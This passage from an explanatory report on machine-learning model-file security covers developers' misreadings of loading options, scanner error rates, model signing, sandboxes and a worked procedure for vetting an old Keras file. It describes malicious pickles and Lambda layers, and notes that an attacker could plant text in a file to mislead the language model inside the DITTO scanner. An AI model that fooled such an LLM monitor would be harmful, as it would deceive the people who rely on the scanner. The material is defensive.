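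These tests make it very unlikely that chance explains the differences, but they can't show whether other engineers would answer the same way, because the sample was small and the respondents chose to take part. Digregorio and colleagues call their findings indicative, not representative. Each person also saw both versions of a script, so the contrast itself may have led them to assume that one was meant to be safe.

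### How far the worry fell

Respondents who felt more comfortable with safe mode or weights-only loading turned on were partly justified. Both options block the easiest attacks, so respondents were right to score those scripts higher, though not necessarily right about how much higher.

Safe mode reassured respondents too much. With it on, the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to eight. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, so only four of the 44 respondents who weren't specialists still mentioned the risk. The same researchers had found several ways to run code with safe mode on, including one that needed only an older file format.

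Even if those 44 people had been a random sample, the true share of non-specialists who still worry could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. The top of that range is still low for a danger that had not gone away. The specialists did better, although five of the nine did not mention code execution either.

The figures may exaggerate the misunderstanding somewhat. Respondents were explaining their discomfort, so someone who knew of a small remaining risk and accepted it might not have mentioned it. The survey also measured comfort rather than behaviour, so someone who rated their comfort with a script nine out of ten might still load only files from colleagues.

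The answers about the PyTorch script with weights-only loading off are at least as troubling. Of the 53 respondents, 25 did not mention code execution as a worry, even though the script reads an unrestricted pickle. Only about half seemed to know that turning the option off is unsafe, although the person who reported the TorchScript flaw wrote in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that "everyone knows" this.

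The names of the options may explain part of this. Someone who has never used Keras can guess that `safe_mode=False` is risky, but `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load. If so, the word "safe" makes people more careful when the option is off and less careful when it is on.

Digregorio and colleagues also suggest that the name may explain why safe mode had the larger effect. Or people may have seen a risk in having to get the model's definition separately, they suggest. That would be a sensible worry, since the definition is ordinary Python code. The survey can't separate these explanations because the Keras and PyTorch scripts differed in both respects. Researchers could test the effect of the name by showing people the same script with the option renamed.

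### Misreadings by people who look for information

Reading the documentation does not always correct a wrong assumption. The cybersecurity researchers who misjudged how Keras treats `.h5` files had read the relevant page. They were experts in software or machine learning security and regularly competed in the DEF CON hacking contest finals. According to OSV, the colleague who questioned them was careful not to hint that there was a flaw.

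Their mistake is understandable, because the page did not explain what Keras would do when asked to load such a file in safe mode. A reader could expect Keras to reject the file, show a warning, or load it without protection. The experts did not consider the last possibility, which is the most dangerous.

This informal test isn't independent of the survey, because Digregorio and colleagues reported the same flaw. But it suggests that more security training alone would not prevent such mistakes.

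Some developers also misunderstand `trust_remote_code`, the Hugging Face setting that lets Python files from a model's repository run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) examines 612 posts from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face that discuss this setting or its PyTorch Hub counterpart, `trust_repo`, and sorts them by the concerns developers raised.

One recurring mistake was thinking that `trust_remote_code` only gives permission to load metadata (descriptive information about the model). Someone who believes this could unknowingly allow a stranger's code to run.

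Other developers confused `trust_remote_code` with choosing a revision. Turning on `trust_remote_code` lets a repository's code run, while choosing a revision fixes the exact version to download, so later changes to the code don't reach the user. A developer who thinks one setting includes the other may run code that has changed since they last looked at it.

Many developers understood the danger. Some refused to turn the setting on, and others copied repositories and edited the files by hand to avoid needing it. Some also asked for the custom code to become part of the official library so they would not have to make the decision.

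These posts can't show how common each belief is. People usually post when something has gone wrong, so the search would miss an engineer who turned the setting on without a second thought. It was also difficult to judge which posts were relevant. Two researchers did so separately, and their agreement score was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A senior colleague settled the differences.

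### Safety advice in code-checking tools

Engineers may also learn about loading options from a code-checking tool's warning. One such tool, Bandit, added a check for PyTorch's loading function in version 1.7.10. The check's page shows an example call that does not set `weights_only`, which Bandit reports as a medium-severity problem. The page describes turning the option on as safe but does not give the PyTorch version this requires.

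An engineer who followed this advice with PyTorch 2.5 would still have been exposed to malicious TorchScript files, and a reviewer would have seen nothing wrong in the code.

Another tool recommends a less protected function. Xygeni's *Unsafe Cookie*, which is about loading PyTorch models despite its title, suggests replacing `torch.load` with `torch.jit.load` when feasible, because TorchScript models "do not rely on pickle and are thus safer".

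This is the same mistake as judging a file by its format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists TorchScript among the formats that can carry an attacker's code. Current versions of PyTorch use weights-only loading by default, and an engineer who made the recommended change would lose that protection.

Xygeni's page also recommends loading only trusted files, checking that nobody has altered them, and using a sandbox when an untrusted file is unavoidable. An engineer who did all of this would be reasonably well protected. But people are probably most likely to follow the advice to replace one function call with another, because that is much less work than setting up a sandbox.

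### Old versions still in use

An engineer can know what an option does in the latest release and still be running an older one. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads of Keras from 5 to 26 March 2025, when version 3.9.0 was the newest. It was also the most downloaded, but the next two versions, 2.15.0 (1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (900,000), were both from 2023. No other release of Keras 3 passed 500,000 downloads.

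Both older versions accept `safe_mode=True` but ignore it for `.h5` files, and a scanner that relies on the CVE for that gap would not flag either version.

Downloads are weak evidence of what people believe, since a team may keep an old version to reproduce earlier results. Digregorio and colleagues point out that compatibility often takes priority over security in machine learning.

People who had upgraded to 3.9.0 were not fully protected either, since JFrog described a way around its new restriction that same month.

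Ultralytics, which develops a popular family of image-recognition models, warned its users about the TorchScript flaw in *CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch*. It told them to upgrade to PyTorch 2.6.0 or later, preferably the newest compatible version, and to get weights only from official and trusted sources. The advice was good, but anyone who upgraded to 2.6.0 and thought the problem was solved still had the memory flaws that PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.

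Scanners can now find those flaws more easily, because OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists them under the correct package name, `torch`.

### How developers choose formats

Casey and colleagues studied how developers responded to SafeTensors. They selected 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format's release in September 2022 and were still receiving updates from their owners in 2024. Of 4,889 recorded changes to model files, 418 added a SafeTensors file, and 95.7% of those came from an automatic conversion tool.

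The tool converts a PyTorch file and sends the repository's owner a request to add the converted file. Casey and colleagues examined 43,596 such requests and found that owners had accepted 13.9%, while 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face staff accepted 93% of requests to their repositories.

Casey and colleagues suggest that most developers either don't trust the tool or don't want to use it. A simpler explanation for many of the open requests is that anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so a request may arrive in a repository whose owner never asked for it and no longer checks the repository.

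Some of the hesitation was also justified, because owners had good reason to test a converted file before accepting it. In the 27 requests with comments from at least two people, the main concern was whether the converted model still worked, and some developers reported files that crashed or gave worse results. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service.

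Even successful conversions rarely removed the risk, because 98.7% of the repositories that added a SafeTensors file also kept the old PyTorch file. A user who sees the safer format may reasonably think the repository no longer contains a pickle, while an older script continues to load one.

Developers can also choose the safer format for reasons other than safety. One wrote that the point of SafeTensors was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in faster loading. That is only one comment, but it shows why a safe format's popularity is poor evidence that people understand the danger.

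More recent figures suggest that publishers are moving away from pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickles in 929 of them (9.3%). The most downloaded of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. NVIDIA and IBM also published popular ones.

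Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9% for March 2025, but the two figures can't be compared directly. Their study included older repositories and identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked many uncertain files individually. The later figure does show that most publishers of popular new models now do without pickle, though users of older models still have to deal with the remaining pickle files.

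### What developers write when they load a model

Code is better evidence of behaviour than a survey. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories.

Some of these references are harmless. The most common one, for example, is to a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and a model's name can appear in code that never loads it.

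Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They traced how each program used the model's name and searched for recurring patterns. Often the program passed the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model. They found no step in any of the patterns that checked where the model came from or removed dangerous content. Some programs also set `trust_remote_code=True` in the same call that loaded a flagged model.

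This fits the survey's description of engineers who leave security to the framework, but it doesn't show what the engineers who wrote this code were thinking. They may have written it before Protect AI flagged the model, or never have seen the flag. Their employer may also check models before anyone can use them, and that check wouldn't appear in the program. Because the researchers searched for the most frequent patterns, they could have missed a check that only a few careful projects use.

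The study also has little data on Keras, since only five of the 817 repositories mainly used it, while 332 used Hugging Face's Transformers library.

The assumption that somebody else has checked a file can spread through a widely used model. Nguyen and colleagues found 449 repositories that referred to `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a text classifier that Protect AI had flagged because of its pickle. Other developers had trained 24 models from it, and only four of those used SafeTensors. The rest kept the older PyTorch file format, so their users may have to load a pickle because of a choice someone else made for an earlier model.

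## The documents' advice in practice: trusted sources, scans and sandboxes

The frameworks' developers mostly tell engineers to load model files only from sources they trust, and several recommend a sandbox for all other files. Some model hubs scan the files they host and label them with the result. Engineers still have to work out which sources to trust, how far to rely on a label and what to keep out of the sandbox.

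### Who made the file, and has anyone changed it?

Trusting a source usually means believing that a particular person or company made the file, that nobody has changed it since, and that its maker was careful. Any of these can be false even if the other two are true.

The name on a hub page is weak evidence of who made a file. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of Hugging Face accounts that imitate well-known organizations, and a researcher who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site in 2023. An attacker with such a token could have uploaded files under the real owner's name, and some owners can change hundreds of models. Siddiq and colleagues expect users to be more willing to run code from an account with a good reputation, which makes a hijacked account especially useful to an attacker.

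Someone else may also be able to take over a model's name after its owner deletes or transfers it. Programs that fetch the model by name will then download the new owner's files. Palo Alto Networks calls this Model Namespace Reuse and found that it affected Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and thousands of open-source projects.

Even if the original repository is clean, an attacker may change the file before the user's program loads it. Siddiq and colleagues list compromised mirrors and proxies as ways this can happen, along with the cache, the folder where a program keeps downloaded models for reuse. If an attacker replaces a file in the cache, the program will load the replacement every time without going back to the hub.

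### What a signature proves

Model signing is meant to deal with these problems. A publisher computes a hash of the model and signs it with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on the site used this. They propose Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software that spares publishers from looking after keys:

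1. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms that they control a certain account.
2. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account, typically for only ten minutes.
3. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the combined result.
4. The tool records the signature in a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The publisher no longer needs the private key.
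5. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model. Users hash their own copy and check that everything matches.

Signing takes little time for most models. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.4 seconds. A model of about 2,300 gigabytes took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. A user has to repeat the hashing, but checking the signature afterwards takes about six milliseconds.

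Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as confirming that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators", which is a little too strong. A valid signature shows that someone in control of a certain account signed these exact files. It is good evidence that nobody has changed the files since, but weaker evidence of who made them, because anyone can sign a copy of someone else's model. It doesn't show that the maker was careful. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does or how its publisher produced it.

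| What went wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A hub or mirror changed the file after signing | Yes |
| An attacker with a stolen hub token replaced the file but could not sign as the maker | Yes, if the user insists on the maker's signature |
| An attacker took over the account that the maker signs with | No, but the maker may notice a strange entry in the log |
| A lookalike account signed its own malicious file | Only if the user notices the wrong name |
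| An employee added code before the company signed the model | No |
| The maker saved the model with risky contents, such as a Lambda layer | No |

The log is useful only if publishers watch it for signatures they didn't make. It also doesn't record where a user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both. An old version's signature also stays valid, so a mirror could keep offering a file that the maker has withdrawn.

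Publishers also have to sign everything that affects how a model runs. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), they commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings files. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal changes to a settings file like the one that could run code in Uni2TS. The tool by Meiklejohn and colleagues covers these files too by hashing the whole folder.

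Some large publishers have started signing their models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a July 2025 announcement from NVIDIA that it signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, using a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking these signatures at download is still a manual step. Red Hat ships a tool that can check them automatically when a company starts a model on its servers, while an engineer who loads a model on a laptop has to remember to check.

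### Was the maker careful?

A well-known company may still publish its models in a risky format. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found more than 500 popular models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel in repositories that offered only pickle files. These files are probably harmless, but a user who loads one without restrictions relies entirely on the company, and on every step in the file's delivery, for safety.

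People who adapt a model can also reintroduce risks that its original makers avoided. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in SafeTensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions to which the adapters had added a pickle with their training settings. Siddiq and colleagues warn that well-meaning publishers may also include insecure start-up code or leave passwords in their files.

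An engineer can check the files for some evidence of how careful the publisher is, such as whether it offers SafeTensors and whether the model needs custom code. This evidence is a better guide to the risk of loading a file than the publisher's fame.

### How many malicious models are there?

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags anything that can run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose, which would include a Lambda layer that divides by 255, so these figures are not a count of malicious models.

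Confirmed attacks are much rarer. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a detection system that researchers built and ran at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 13 in every 100,000. The true number was probably higher, since the count includes only the models the system caught, and the figure is now two years old.

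### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. One is a general antivirus program, one looks for risky names in pickles, and two come from Protect AI and JFrog. The site shows the most severe result as the file's overall label.

In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded undisguised demonstrations of the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops, several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they added ordinary Keras models and models with a Lambda layer that did nothing. The table shows the main results.

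| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Keras model without a Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file with a malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5` file with a malicious Lambda layer | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file that names a function outside Keras | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
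| `.keras` file that turns safe mode off | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

Using several scanners helped, because Protect AI and JFrog each caught an attack that the other missed. But the harmless Lambda layers got the same overall label as the malicious ones, and JFrog's report on them wrongly mentioned malicious code. The label on the Skops files was worse, because no scanner could read them and an accurate label would have been "Not checked".

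Of the 53 practitioners in the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners. That is reasonable up to a point, since the scanners caught most of the malicious files, but anyone downloading a Skops file would be wrong to feel more comfortable because of them.

Hugging Face may have improved its scanners since then, but more recent results for pickles show a similar problem with false alarms. Qin and colleagues looked up the site's labels for 8,859 pickle files in their sample of recent repositories and found 5,840 marked as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. They examined all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of Ultralytics' image-recognition models, which use an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. Another 685 pickles had no valid result.

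The person loading the file also has to see the label. In an older article, Protect AI pointed out that Hugging Face showed warnings on its website but not to users who downloaded and loaded a flagged model from a program.

### How often scanners are wrong

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the names of the functions it uses. ModelScan looks for names on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags anything outside a short list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. All of them have trouble with functions that have both legitimate and malicious uses.

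Qin and colleagues built a scanner called DITTO to deal with this. It follows a pickle's instructions step by step but records the risky ones instead of carrying them out. It then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a large language model, which judges whether the file is just rebuilding a model. They compared DITTO with the three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could analyze.

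| Scanner | Files analyzed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The comparison probably favours DITTO because about two thirds of the files came from the researchers' own study of where existing scanners fall short, including the 21 false alarms from Hugging Face. DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when run with GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, though most of those were simple demonstrations that did no real harm. It made no mistakes with a Gemini model. An attacker could also try to mislead the language model with text inside the file. One such attempt failed, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

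A scanner can look accurate because it returns no result for difficult files. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested ModelScan on 135 kinds of artificial pickle and PyTorch files. It classified 67 correctly and returned no result for the other 68, of which 48 were malicious. A company that treats "no alert" as "safe" would have accepted those 48. Two other scanners caught all of them but also flagged most of the harmless files.

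Because malicious models are rare, even a good scanner will produce mostly false alarms. If 13 of every 100,000 files are malicious, as in the 2024 count, a scanner that catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.7% of the rest would flag about 713 files, 700 of them harmless. At PickleScan's false alarm rate, it would flag nearly 29,000 harmless files. These figures are only illustrative, since the 2024 count wasn't limited to pickles and a deliberately targeted company is much more likely to receive a malicious file.

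Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort, catches many known attacks, and can sometimes flag a problem before an official warning appears. Protect AI says its scanner alerted users to models affected by CVE-2025-1550 in Keras before the flaw was public. But attackers can test their files against the same scanners and change them until they pass. An alert is therefore a good reason to examine a file more closely, but other precautions are still needed when a scan finds nothing.

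### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox can limit the damage from an attack that a scan misses. A common choice is a container, which has its own files and network settings but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system and is usually harder to break out of.

How much a sandbox helps depends on what is inside it. The malicious models that Kellas and colleagues collected read sensitive files, made network connections and opened reverse shells. The table compares an empty sandbox with one an engineer has set up for convenience.

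| What the hostile code tries | Empty sandbox without a network | Sandbox with a cloud access key, company data and internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | Finds none | Takes the key and can use it elsewhere |
| Copy private data | Finds none | Sends it to the attacker |
| Open a reverse shell | Cannot connect | Gives the attacker control inside the sandbox |
| Tamper with files that the engineer will take out | Can succeed | Can succeed |

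The second sandbox protects the engineer's laptop, but the key and the data may be worth more to the attacker. Shared folders are also a risk. If the sandbox shares a model cache with the rest of the machine, hostile code inside it could replace other models there, and the engineer might later load one of them outside the sandbox.

An operator can easily keep a sandbox empty when first inspecting a model file, but a model in use needs data, such as the medical scans it classifies. The operator can still block network access and withhold every other file. However, a model can also leak a file through its predictions, as HiddenLayer's image model showed, so the process should have access only to the data it needs for the current request.

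Some people get isolation without setting it up. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the data science platform Kaggle relies mainly on its isolated online notebooks for security and doesn't publicly document any scanning of users' models. Someone who downloads a model from Kaggle to a laptop loses that protection. Qin and colleagues used an isolated container to load PyTorch files whose format they were unsure of. It is hard to tell from published code how many engineers do the same, because the line that loads a model looks the same whether or not it runs in a sandbox.

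### Loading rules made for each library

A sandbox limits the damage from hostile code that is already running, while PickleBall, the loader by Kellas and colleagues, is meant to prevent a pickle from starting such code.

The user specifies which library and class the model should belong to. PickleBall then reads the library's source code, starting from that class. It records which other classes the model's parts may have and which functions the library uses to restore them, and repeats this for each class it finds. This produces a list of names that the model file may mention and a list of functions that it may call. For the 16 libraries in the researchers' test, the first list had between 767 and 1,816 names and the second had at most 64 functions.

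If a file contains a name that isn't on the list, PickleBall replaces it with a harmless placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if code later tries to use the placeholder. This lets it load benign models that contain details not needed for predictions, such as training records.

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models in the test, compared with 62.3% for weights-only loading. The difference came from libraries such as Flair, where PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models and weights-only loading failed on all 18. PickleBall loaded only 19 of 63 models from two versions of the YOLO image-recognition software, partly because those models use inconsistent names for the same classes.

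Weights-only loading, like PickleBall, blocked all 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless, which hardly changes the result.

PickleBall takes about 14 seconds to prepare the lists for a typical library and adds little to loading time. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze it. They knew of no attack that misuses the functions PickleBall permits, but did not rule one out.

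### A worked decision: an old HDF5 model from a hub

Suppose a team needs an image classifier from 2019 that exists only as an `.h5` file on a hub. PickleBall won't help, because the file isn't a pickle. The file may contain a Lambda layer, and older versions of Keras would run the layer's code even with safe mode on.

The team should first check whether the account still belongs to the original maker. After so many years, someone else may control the name, and the file probably has no signature. If the maker's own website or paper gives a hash, the team can compare it with the hash of the download. Otherwise, the team should record the download's hash and use only that copy. This protects the team if someone later replaces the file, but it doesn't show that the team's copy is harmless.

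Next comes the scan. If the hub marks the file as unsafe, the reason may be a harmless Lambda layer, so the team should find out what the scanner objected to. If the hub marks it as safe, the team should still carry on with the remaining steps:

1. Set up a sandbox with no network, no credentials and no company data, and copy the file into it.
2. Read the model's structure without loading the model. An `.h5` file stores the structure as JSON text, which a general HDF5 tool can display. Look for Lambda layers and anything else unfamiliar.
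3. If there are none, load the file with safe mode on, using Keras 3.15.0 or later, or 3.12.3 for a team that needs the older series. Both have the fix for `.h5` files and the later checks on links to other files.
4. Run some ordinary test images and check that the predictions make sense.

If all this goes well, the safest way to use the model outside the sandbox is to rebuild it. The team writes the layers in its own code, following the structure it has read, and loads only the weights from the old file, so that nothing in that file determines which code runs. Rebuilding a common design takes perhaps a few hours.

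If the structure does contain a Lambda layer, Keras will not load the file, and the error message will include instructions for turning safe mode off. Instead of turning it off, the team should decode the saved function and read it. If the function only divides the inputs by 255, they can replace the Lambda layer with Keras's standard rescaling layer and load the weights as before.

The file may also fail to load because it's too old for Keras 3. An old version of Keras 2 might open it, but would ignore safe mode, so the sandbox would be the only protection. The team would have to treat anything it took out of the sandbox as untrusted. It should take out only the weights, in a format that can't contain code.

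If nobody can work out what a Lambda layer does, the team can either run every prediction in a sandbox or train a new model to replace the old one. For an image classifier from 2019, training a new model is probably less work.
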